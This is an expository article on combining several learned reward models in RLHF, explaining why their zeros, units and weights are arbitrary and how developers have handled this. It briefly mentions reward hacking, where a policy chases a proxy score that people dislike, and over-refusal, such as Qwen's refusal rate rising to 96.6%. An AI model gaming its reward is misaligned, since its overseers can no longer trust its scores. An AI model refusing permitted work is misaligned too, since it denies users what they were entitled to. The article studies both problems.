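# Combining Several Learned Reward Models When Their Scales Are Arbitrary

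## Training one model on several learned scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. A model that has only learned to continue text may follow a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals, so developers first fine-tune it on example conversations to make it reply to questions. They then use RLHF to improve the replies. People compare answers, a second network learns a score from their comparisons, and the language model is trained to increase that score, so nobody has to write a definition of a good answer.

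Developers usually want more than one quality in an answer, most commonly helpfulness and harmlessness, and many teams learn a separate score for each. The training algorithm uses one number per answer, so the team has to combine the two scores, and how it combines them affects which answers the model learns to give.

### From comparisons to a policy

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The reference policy is the same model before RLHF began. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 as the standard recipe. OpenAI fine-tuned a model on roughly 10,000 examples, trained a scorer on 33,000 prompts, and then optimised the model on 31,000 prompts. Recipes in 2026 have more stages, and many laboratories now train several specialist models and distil them into one, but the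 scorer and the optimisation step work much as before.

To train the scorer, annotators read a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. The scorer, or reward model, is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number r(y) for an answer y. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference in scores:

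P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point gap gives it 88%. Fitting adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons.

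In the last step the policy generates answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its score without restraint tends to find answers that score well and that people dislike. Developers call this reward hacking. To limit it they charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy π₀:

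J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀).

The first term is the average reward of answers drawn from the policy π. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers drawn from π. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point π₀, which leaves less room to increase reward.

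The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Write

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective leaves

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimum. Dropping the normalizing constant gives π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula is a good guide to how the reward affects the policy. For any two answers y₁ and y₂, the optimal policy's odds of y₁ over y₂ are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

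The size of the gap between two answers' rewards matters, as well as their order. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which people would prefer one answer to a reference answer 99% of the time and a second answer to the same reference 99.9% of the time. If the reference answer is already good, a reader would notice little difference between the two. But with β = 1, training on the raw scores makes the second answer ten times as likely, relative to the first, as it was before training.

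### Why one score is seldom enough

Helpfulness and harmlessness still conflict on some prompts in newer models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), during reinforcement learning for safety, the language model Beam's refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to its starting point, while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later distillation stage lowered refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%.

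A team could still train one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tested this with 54 reward models built on two families of small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They trained some on helpfulness comparisons, some on harmlessness comparisons and some on a mix of both. The mixed models often did worse than those trained on one kind. On a set of test pairs designed so that the worse answer looks better, the harmlessness models chose correctly 74% of the time, the helpfulness models 23% and the mixed models 21%. On an easy test of ordinary instruction-following, the mixed models matched the helpfulness models at about 88%. On these two tests, then, the mixed models performed much like the helpfulness models and lacked the harmlessness models' advantage on misleading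 answers.

These models are small, and larger ones may well suffer less interference between the two sets of comparisons. But at any model size, where the two sets conflict, a score fitted to the merged data depends on how many of each the developers happened to include, which makes the trade-off harder to see and change.

Using several scores may also make reward hacking harder, since a policy can't get a high reward by inflating only one of them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combined a scorer trained on comparisons with one trained on ratings of separate attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. When they used the combination for reinforcement learning, quality as measured by a larger reward model rose steadily along with the training reward. When they used it to pick the best of several sampled answers,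 it did worse than the comparison-trained scorer alone, which they attributed to the weakness of the attribute scorer.

### The weighted sum

The usual way to get back to one number is to add:

r(y) = w₁·r₁(y) + w₂·r₂(y),

with weights w₁ and w₂ that the developers choose. The policy then trains on r exactly as it would on a single reward. A typical recent experiment appears in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026), where the objective is w₁ times a helpfulness term plus (1 − w₁) times a harmlessness term, each based on the best of four sampled answers. The reward models are Bradley–Terry scorers, and the experiment repeats the training at different values of w₁ to trace how much of one reward the policy gives up for the other.

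Summing rewards lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats a reference answer 90% of the time on each of two properties with one that wins 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. Their raw totals are nearly equal, so training on the unweighted sum gives the balanced answer no advantage.

The choice of weights is also hard to undo after training. With a small β, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the answer with the highest total score under the chosen weights. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that if a user's own weights favour a different answer, the trained policy serves that user strictly worse than a system that generates candidates and then applies the user's weights.

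People often pick the weights and look at the results. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI chose them more carefully. Their total reward was a helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of safety features, such as the probability that an answer contains judgemental language. They fitted the weights so that the total would rank sets of synthetic answers in the order they derived from a written policy on how the model should behave. The trade-off between helpfulness and safety therefore came from the policy document and the researchers who turned it into rankings, not from the helpfulness comparisons.

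### How two developers combined helpfulness and safety

Meta's Llama 2 chat models of 2023 are the best-documented early case. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons, with separate instructions for judging helpfulness and safety. Meta trained a reward model for each because, it said, the two goals sometimes conflict and a single model has difficulty scoring both well. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was smaller on safety comparisons, where the safety model agreed 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%, probably in part because the helpfulness model was also trained on safety comparisons.

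Meta put the safety and helpfulness scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and switched between them rather than adding them. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to draw unsafe answers or if the answer's safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. Meta then undid the 0-to-1 scaling and whitened the result (rescaled it to a standard mean and spread), partly to keep the reward in balance with the KL penalty. It set the penalty's weight, β, at 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

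Switching between scores does not entirely avoid trading one against the other. Suppose an untagged prompt gets two answers, one unsafe with a safety score of 0.14 and one safe but useless with a helpfulness score of 0.05. The rule uses the safety score as the reward for the first answer and the helpfulness score for the second, so the unsafe answer gets the higher reward even though the two numbers are on different scales.

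The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes safety training for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The team first rewarded only safety, giving an answer 1 if the team's safety classifier passed it and 0 if not. The model learned to refuse, and its refusal rate in ordinary (non-reasoning) mode rose from 12.9% to 96.6% on test prompts that were mostly harmful. The team then added a separate helpfulness reward model. Each answer now received its helpfulness score, capped at −10 if the answer was unsafe and at −5 if it was a refusal. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%. One outside judge rated 98.1% of the new model's answers safe, up from 64.7% before training, and a second, stricter judge rated 86.5% safe, up from 47.5%.

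The result is an improvement on blanket refusal, but the constants are positions on the helpfulness model's own scale. If that model gave ordinary answers scores of around −8, a refusal at −5 would score higher, and the same rule would train the policy to refuse. The constants work only if the model's typical scores are well above them.

For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, DeepSeek-AI trained a helpfulness scorer on 66,000 comparisons and a safety scorer on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that each general query belonged to one of the two datasets and only the matching scorer rated the answer, so no answer received both scores. The total reward was still a plain sum of the reward model's score, a format reward and a language reward, which was the share of words in the intended language, from 0 to 1. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*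 (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score for GPT-5.

### Four answers to one prompt

An example with invented numbers makes such rules easier to compare. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key. Answer A gives complete instructions. B explains the general method but omits the details a thief would need. C mostly recommends a locksmith, and D declines. One reward model scores the answers for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

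| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Raw sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| C | 2 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With both weights equal to one, A has the highest sum. If the reference policy gives the four answers equal probability and β is 1, the optimal policy gives A 84% of the time, B 14%, C a little over 1% and D about 0.2%. With β = 2, the policy stays closer to the reference policy, and the shares become 63%, 26%, 8% and 3%.

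A wins because the sum counts one point of helpfulness as equal to one point of harmlessness. A scores 3 points higher than B on helpfulness and 1.2 points lower on harmlessness, so its total is 1.8 points higher. Nothing in the data supports treating these points as equal. Annotators judged which answers were more helpful in one set of comparisons and which were less harmful in the other, but nobody asked them whether the extra help in A was worth the extra harm. Nor can anyone work this out from the scores afterwards, because each scorer was fitted to its own comparisons and the two share neither a zero nor a unit. Equal weights, like any others, reflect the developers' choice about how much harmlessness should count relative to helpfulness.

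## What preference comparisons reveal about a reward, and what they leave open

In statistics, data identify a quantity if unlimited data of the same kind would leave only one possible value for it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, preference comparisons identify a reward model's unit but not its zero. The unit reflects how consistently the annotators chose, which has little to do with how much anything mattered to them.

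### The zero is free on every prompt

Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so only the gap r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) enters the loss, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Now add a constant C(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x, choosing a different constant for each prompt if you like:

[r(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + C(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

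Every predicted probability stays the same, so no number of comparisons can separate r from r + C.

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, nothing else remains open. Unlimited comparisons reveal the probability P that annotators prefer y₁, and inverting the logistic function gives the gap:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log(P / (1 − P)).

Once we know the gap between each answer and one fixed answer, only C(x) is missing.

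The optimal policy for a single reward does not depend on C(x), because the constant multiplies every answer's weight and the normalising constant Z by the same factor, exp(C(x)/β), which cancels. These constants are also not what makes weighted sums arbitrary, since w₁C₁(x) + w₂C₂(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels in the same way. In the locked car example, adding 10 to all four harmlessness scores would leave the policy giving answer A 84% of the time.

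An offset that differs between prompts does matter for rules that depend on the level of a score, such as taking the lower of two rewards, adding their log-sigmoids or applying a cutoff. Qwen's rule in the previous section capped the reward for a refusal at −5. Suppose the helpfulness model typically gave −2 to answers about cooking and −8 to answers about law. On cooking, the cap would put every refusal at least 3 points below a typical answer. On law, a refusal that scored around −8 would already be below the cap, so the rule would not lower its score. The comparisons used to train the helpfulness model could not reveal this difference between topics.

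*Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the minimum or median of several reward models is meaningless when each model can add an arbitrary constant to its scores for a prompt. It proposes a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair. The penalty settles the constant by pulling each pair's average towards zero, but it does this whether both answers are terrible or both are excellent.

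A trained network still gives each prompt some average score level, even when the loss does not determine it. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured this level in six reward models, three trained on pairs and three on ratings. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, where average human ratings hardly differed from prompt to prompt, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the models' scores. On the older HelpSteer dataset, where human ratings did vary by prompt, the models' average scores had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with the human averages. The level therefore carries some information about quality, but much of its variation is not reflected in human ratings.

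### The unit is the annotators' inconsistency

Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons determine the unit of the reward, although people often say that r and 2r fit them equally well. If annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ 73.1% of the time, the gap between their scores is 1.0. Doubling the scores would raise the predicted rate to 88.1%, which enough comparisons would rule out.

The unit comes from an assumption about noise. One way to derive the Bradley–Terry model is to suppose that an annotator perceives each answer's value with a random error and picks the answer that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the difference between two errors is logistic. Let v be the value of an answer on whatever scale the annotator has in mind, and s the size of the errors. Then

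P = σ((v₁ − v₂) / s).

Training assumes s = 1, so the reward it recovers is v/s. One point of reward is the amount of value equal to s.

If we do not know the size of the errors, the comparisons cannot tell us. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove this for a model with Gaussian errors, in which each answer has a mean reward r and its own spread s. The probability of preferring y₁ is

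Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiply every r and every s by the same positive number and nothing changes. The Bradley–Terry model escapes this only because it fixes the noise in advance. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise notes that preference data involve two unknown functions, the reward and the difficulty of judging it, and that standard RLHF sets the second to 1 everywhere.

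More consistent annotators therefore produce larger gaps between scores, even when their preferences are no stronger. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates the reverse case, in which doubling the annotator's noise halves every gap, so the annotator's accuracy on a pair it had labelled correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%.

In the car example, B scored 1.2 points above A on harmlessness, so annotators judged B the less harmful answer 77% of the time. Suppose the developers write clearer guidelines and the figure rises to 92%, although no annotator has changed their mind about how bad it is to help a car thief. The gap doubles to 2.4. If the other harmlessness gaps also double, the four sums become 8, 7.4, 5.8 and 4. With β = 1 and equal weights, the policy's probability of giving A falls from 84% to 60%, and its probability of giving B rises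 from 14% to 33%. If the gaps grew to more than 2.5 times their original size, B would become more likely than A.

The noise also includes real disagreement between people. Suppose 73.1% of annotators always prefer y₁ and the rest always prefer y₂. The fitted gap is 1.0, the same as if every annotator chose y₁ 73.1% of the time. Fang and colleagues explain that when developers train on the share of votes for each answer, a Bradley–Terry model can represent a split vote only by shrinking the gap. A mild preference that everyone shares therefore produces a larger gap than a strong one that divides people.

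One might worry that the logistic curve is itself a guess. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, drops it and allows any cumulative distribution function to link reward gaps to choice probabilities. The multiplier on the reward is then, in his phrase, "swallowed into the CDF", the unknown curve. The relative sizes of the gaps survive if the answers are varied enough, because gaps add up. If y₁ beats y₂ by u and y₂ beats y₃ by v, then y₁ beats y₃ by u + v. Let m(u) be the gap that some rival scoring gives wherever the true gap is u. The rival's gaps must add up too, so

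m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v),

and the only increasing functions with this property are m(u) = a·u with a > 0. With enough variety, then, we need to know the exact curve only to fix the unit.

### Noisy choices, perfect rankings and lotteries

Preference data includes other kinds besides comparisons, and some kinds reveal more than others. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what several kinds of data would leave open about the reward, even in unlimited amounts. They studied sequential tasks, in which an agent moves through states and collects a reward at each step. A trajectory is one complete run, and its return is the total reward with later steps discounted. For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt with a full answer, and the return is the answer's score.

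| Unlimited data on whole trajectories | What can still change in their returns |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons, with logistic noise of known strength | An added constant |
| Comparisons without any errors | An added constant, the unit and possibly more |
| Choices between lotteries over trajectories | An added constant and the unit |

(All three also leave open the reward for steps that can never occur, and how reward is spread over the steps of a trajectory.)

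The noisy comparisons leave only one constant undetermined because the labeller in this setting can compare trajectories with different starting points. RLHF annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons leave one constant undetermined for each prompt. If the labeller can also compare fragments of trajectories, including the empty fragment, the comparisons determine the constant too, because the empty fragment has a return of zero.

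A labeller who sometimes errs reveals more about a reward than one who never does. A perfect labeller always picks the better answer, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so any increasing transformation of the scores would give the same choices between single answers to one prompt. A noisy labeller errs more often when the gap in scores is small, so the frequency of errors measures the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

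Lotteries measure gaps without relying on mistakes. Suppose someone judging helpfulness is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 62.5% chance of A and a 37.5% chance of D. Then

r(B) = 0.625·r(A) + 0.375·r(D),

which fits the helpfulness scores of 5, 8 and 0 in the example. It fits equally well if we double all three, so the unit stays free. Lotteries would give a better account of how much more helpful A is than B, relative to other differences in helpfulness, but separate lotteries about helpfulness and harmlessness would still leave the exchange rate between them open.

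### Why one reward tolerates an ambiguity that a sum does not

Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity in a reward as harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. For a single reward with an unknown unit, the unit doesn't affect which answer scores highest. It does affect the policy when there is a KL penalty, because doubling the reward is equivalent to halving β. But Kallus shows that the unit stops mattering if the team fixes how far the policy may move from the reference policy, instead of fixing β. A team that adjusts β until the policy behaves well is correcting for the unit, even if it doesn't realize it.

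Now let a₁ and a₂ be the unknown multipliers of two rewards. The sum is

w₁·a₁·r₁(x, y) + w₂·a₂·r₂(x, y).

If a₁ and a₂ both double, the team can double β and get the same policy. If only a₂ doubles, no value of β compensates, because β divides the whole sum. The team could compensate only by resetting the weights, and to do that it would have to know how the ratio a₁/a₂ had changed.

In the car example, tripling the harmlessness scores leaves D as the most harmless answer. But the sums for A, B, C and D change from 8, 6.2, 3.9 and 2 to 8, 8.6, 7.7 and 6, so the best answer overall changes from A to B.

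### What sets the scale in practice

So far we have assumed that many annotators vote on each pair, so that we know whether the split is 73% or 88%. Preference datasets often have only one vote per pair. The observed rate for that pair is then 100%, and the best-fitting gap is infinite because the loss keeps falling however large the gap gets. The loss is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10.

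If the training data are separable, meaning the network can rank every pair correctly, it can always lower the loss by multiplying every score by a larger number. The final scale then depends on when the developers stop training and on whatever they add to hold the scores down. Even when the data are not fully separable, near-certain choices are a poor basis for estimating the reward gap between two answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives a bound on the error in estimated gaps that has p(1 − p) in its denominator, where p is a choice probability, so the bound grows without limit as p approaches 1. It recommends comparing answers that are fairly close in quality.

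The model's architecture also affects the scores. A score is usually a linear function of the network's internal representation of an answer, so a training step changes the gap between two answers' scores more when their representations are far apart. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) describes a regulariser by Hong and colleagues that links score growth to this distance and penalises large absolute scores. A stronger penalty gives smaller scores from the same comparisons.

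Some developers change the loss itself. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which deals with role-playing models, subtracts a margin M from the gap before applying the logistic function. M depends on how much more likely the chosen answer is than the rejected one under the reward model, and it changes sign if the two swap places. A pair with 73.1% agreement and M = 1 would therefore get a gap of about 2 instead of 1. ChARM predicted preferences better than ordinary Bradley–Terry training, so the margin may well be worth using, but its scores are no longer measured in units of the annotators' noise.

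A limited set of comparisons may not determine even the order of the answers, let alone the scale of their scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cutoff score for each of their six models that kept the top 30% of answers on one half of the HelpSteer prompts. The same cutoffs kept 26% to 35% on the other half. On HelpSteer2, the cutoffs kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models, though some of that difference may reflect better answers in that dataset. When the researchers retrained a small model with the same settings, the new version ordered 15% to 19% of answer pairs differently.

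Pooling annotators distorts the scale in a different way. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models that give each annotator a trust parameter, which multiplies the score gap: it is large for a consistent annotator, zero for one who guesses and negative for one who reliably picks the worse answer. Ordinary training leaves this parameter out. Suppose half the annotators are careful and half guess, and that for the careful ones y₁ beats y₂ by 2 points and y₂ beats y₃ by 3, so y₁ beats y₃ by 5. Averaging the two groups' choice probabilities and converting back to gaps gives this:

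| Pair | Gap for careful annotators | Gap for the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ and y₂ | 2 | 0.80 |
| y₂ and y₃ | 3 | 0.98 |
| y₁ and y₃ | 5 | 1.08 |

Pooling shrinks the large gaps most, so no single multiplier can undo it. The pooled gaps are also inconsistent, because 0.80 and 0.98 sum to 1.78, but the third gap is 1.08. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that exact Bradley–Terry scores exist only if the signed gaps around every cycle of comparisons sum to zero, and that annotators with uneven attention generally break this condition.

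The fitted scores are then a compromise that depends on which pairs the developers chose. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley–Terry model matches the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward changes with the distribution of compared answers. The fit will put y₁ and y₃ about 1.08 apart if most comparisons in the pool above are between those two, and closer to 1.78 apart if most are between neighbours. A team that collects helpfulness comparisons from one model and harmlessness comparisons from another may therefore change the exchange rate between the two rewards without changing their weights.

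Annotators also find some subjects harder to judge than others. Sun likens fitting one Bradley–Terry model across subjects to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. If annotators can easily tell which of two recipes is more helpful but struggle with tax advice, the same real improvement will raise the reward more for recipes than for tax advice. The exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness would then differ between subjects, even with fixed weights and the same two reward models.

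### Anchor labels and absolute ratings

Setting a reward's zero point requires people to judge answers one at a time. The simplest such judgment is a yes-or-no label, like the safe and unsafe labels DeepSeek used to train its safety scorer. If an answer with score r has probability σ(r) of being labelled "safe", a score of 0 means that "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely, whatever the prompt. The size of one unit still depends on how inconsistent the labellers are.

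A second threshold can separate the reward from the noise. In the method of Fang, Han and colleagues, each answer gets two labels: whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁, and whether it exceeds a high threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of a yes. Converting them with the inverse normal distribution, z = Φ⁻¹(q), gives two equations in two unknowns, with the solution

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

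The thresholds "acceptable" and "good" can be placed at 0 and 1. If an answer is judged acceptable 84% of the time and good 50% of the time, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean r and the spread s are both about 1. If another answer is judged acceptable 69% of the time and good 50% of the time, r is again 1 but s is about 2. The two answers are equally good on average, but judgements of the second vary twice as much. In simulations, the method recovered both the mean and the spread, which training on preferences alone did not.

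This works only if "good" means the same thing for every prompt and every labeller. Existing datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang, Han and colleagues generated them. They took scores from another reward model or from a language model acting as judge, subtracted the average, and placed the thresholds at a low and a high percentile. The unit therefore depends on the spread of another model's scores on a particular collection of answers. That is enough for their purpose of modelling disagreement within one reward, but it is a weaker basis for comparing two rewards. For example, in a collection where nearly every answer is harmless, the high threshold for harmlessness would separate very harmless answers from slightly less harmless ones.

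*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the labels good, normal and bad to tie scores to fixed regions of a rating scale. Adding these labels changed the average result on four reward-model benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on model size. Standard benchmarks mostly test whether a model picks the better of several answers, so giving its scores a more meaningful zero would do little to raise the result.

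Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested more directly what absolute ratings add. Training a reward model to predict ratings penalizes any constant C(x) that moves its average score for a prompt away from the average rating. They trained matched models on HelpSteer, where people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. Some models had to match each prompt's average rating, some had to match averages shuffled between prompts, and some learned only the rating differences between answers to the same prompt. Each model then picked the top 30% of answers across all prompts. With the larger of two model sizes, answers chosen by the models trained on the correct averages were rated 0.12 points higher than those chosen by the models trained only on differences, and 0.11 points higher than those chosen by the models trained on shuffled averages. The models trained only on differences were slightly better at ranking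 answers to the same prompt, with 76.1% accuracy against 75.3%.

Ratings can set a reward's zero point well enough to help, at least in comparing answers across prompts. Using them this way assumes that a 3 on one prompt means the same as a 3 on another, which seems to depend on how people gave the ratings. Differences between prompts accounted for about a quarter of the variance in human helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer, but almost none in HelpSteer2. The two datasets have different answers, raters and instructions, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not tell which of these was responsible.

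Neither remedy determines how to weigh one reward against another. If people rate every answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and again for harmlessness, both scores have a zero and a unit that people can understand, but the raters never judge how many points of harmlessness are worth one point of helpfulness.

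## What a weight means when the units are arbitrary

A weight always multiplies a score, and only the product affects the policy. If a team multiplies every harmlessness score by 3 and divides the weight by 3, the sum stays the same:

w₂·r₂ = (w₂/3)·(3·r₂).

A weight of 1 on harmlessness has no definite meaning until someone specifies how large one point of harmlessness is, and "equal weights" have the same problem. Two teams could weight helpfulness and harmlessness equally, use reward models that rank every answer identically, and still train quite different policies because one team's annotators were more consistent.

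Equal weights are still a tempting default. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* describes the tendency to give different criteria the same weight as one of the main biases in choosing weights.

### The exchange rate in the car example

Let λ be the number of helpfulness points that one point of harmlessness is worth. The totals for the four answers about the locked car are 8 for A, 5 + 1.2λ for B, 2 + 1.9λ for C and 2λ for D. B is 3 points less helpful than A and 1.2 points more harmless, so it overtakes A at λ = 3/1.2 = 2.5. The other crossing points can be calculated the same way.

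| Value of λ | Best answer |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | A, complete instructions |
| 2.5 to 4.29 | B, the general method |
| 4.29 to 20 | C, mostly a referral to a locksmith |
| Above 20 | D, a refusal |

Each of the four answers is best for some λ, and the two sets of comparisons don't rule out any of them. A team can still choose an answer without knowing λ exactly. If it is confident that λ lies between 3 and 4, it can choose B.

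With a KL penalty, the policy shifts gradually instead of switching. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and β = 1, the odds of A over B are exp(3 − 1.2λ). At λ = 1, they are about 6.0 to 1. Tripling the harmlessness scores without changing the weights raises λ to 3, which makes the odds 0.55 to 1.

### Rescaling one reward or all of them

For any two answers, let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the gaps in helpfulness and harmlessness. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds by the exponential of

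(w₁·Δ₁ + w₂·Δ₂) / β.

Developers set w₁, w₂ and β, but only the ratios w₁/β and w₂/β matter. Tripling both rewards has the same effect as tripling both ratios, so it raises the odds of A over B from 6.0 to about 221 unless the developers also triple β.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a related result for repeated training. Training to the optimum k times, each time making the latest policy the new reference policy, produces the policy that a single run would reach with β/k. In the experiments, the reward model's scores followed this pattern, but the true reward was significantly higher with repeated resets than with a lower β. The equivalence applies at the optimum, and real training can reach the same reward model score with better or worse policies.

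Rescaling only one reward changes both the balance between the two and the total pressure on the policy. With weights of 1 and 1, tripling the harmlessness reward is the same as changing the weights to 1 and 3. Harmlessness's share of the total weight rises from half to three quarters, and the total doubles, which has the same effect as halving β.

The effect of tripling the harmlessness scores depends on whether the rewards agree. If one answer is a point better than another on both rewards, its odds against the other rise from 7.4 to 55. In the car example the rewards conflict, so the tripled harmlessness scores mostly cancel the helpfulness scores, and the policy gives the four answers 27%, 49%, 20% and 4% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy falls from 0.90 to 0.24. If the team had multiplied the harmlessness scores by 30 instead, the policy would give D 73% of the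 time and C nearly all the rest of the time, and the divergence would be 0.80.

### Can tuning take care of the units?

Many developers would reply that arbitrary units matter little, because teams choose weights by trial and error. A team trains a model, reads its answers, and raises the weight on harmlessness if the answers seem too risky. If the harmlessness scores had been three times larger, the team would have settled on a weight a third as large and trained the same policy. Any policy reachable with one choice of units is reachable with every other, so an awkward unit only adds some searching for the right weight.

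Tuning the weights by hand seems right for a fixed pair of reward models, provided that their scales stay the same during training and that changing the weights visibly changes the model's behaviour. Neither condition is guaranteed. Hand-tuning is also common outside language models. *PackFlow* (2026), which predicts the structure of molecular crystals, notes that mixing raw energy and force rewards typically requires hand-tuned scaling factors to stop either from dominating.

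The team does have to look at the outputs, because a total score computed with bad weights can't show that the weights are bad. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent trained on a weighted sum of several rewards. The agent improved on grounding, cost and redundancy, and its training score looked healthy throughout, but a smaller share of its answers exactly matched the correct one.

A tuned weight can stop giving the intended result when a reward model changes. Suppose a team settles on a weight of 3 for harmlessness, which makes B the best answer. It then retrains the harmlessness model, and the new version ranks all answers as before but with score gaps 20% smaller. The effective λ falls to 2.4, and A becomes the best answer. The two versions are equally accurate on test comparisons, so the usual check would not reveal the change.

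*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compared ten independently trained reward models and found that the gap between the scores of the accepted and rejected answers varied substantially, so the models differed by more than an added constant. Some of this variance is probably disagreement about the answers themselves, which no weight can fix. In *Helping or Herding?*, reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data, but built on separately pretrained language models, picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. To keep scores consistent from one training run to the next, the developers of the language model InternLM2 added a penalty that confines them to between −5 and 5 (*InternLM2 Technical Report*, 2024). This limits the problem, but one model may still use the whole range and another only half of it.

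Units can also differ between prompts, and then no single weight is right. With the weight of 3, λ is effectively 1.5 on a topic where the harmlessness gaps are half as large, and an answer like A wins. On a topic where the gaps are twice as large, λ is effectively 6, and an answer like C wins. The policy is too permissive on the first topic and too cautious on the second, and changing the weight to improve one makes the other worse. The team could tune a separate weight for each topic, but it would have to sort the prompts by topic and inspect the answers for each one.

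Some evidence suggests that a reward model's scale varies from prompt to prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts with a helpfulness model and compared each score with the answer's rank among the 100. The relation between score and rank differed between prompts, although ten prompts is a small sample. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which is about software-engineering agents, treats Bradley–Terry scores as comparable only within a task and standardises them separately for each task. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) lets the relation between the reward gap and the log-odds vary from one pair of answers to the next.

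Annotators could help by comparing answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* recommends this because such answers tend to differ more in quality, which makes the labels more reliable. These comparisons would also link the scales of different prompts, if people can sensibly say whether a recipe is more helpful than a piece of tax advice.

### Weights that stand for people

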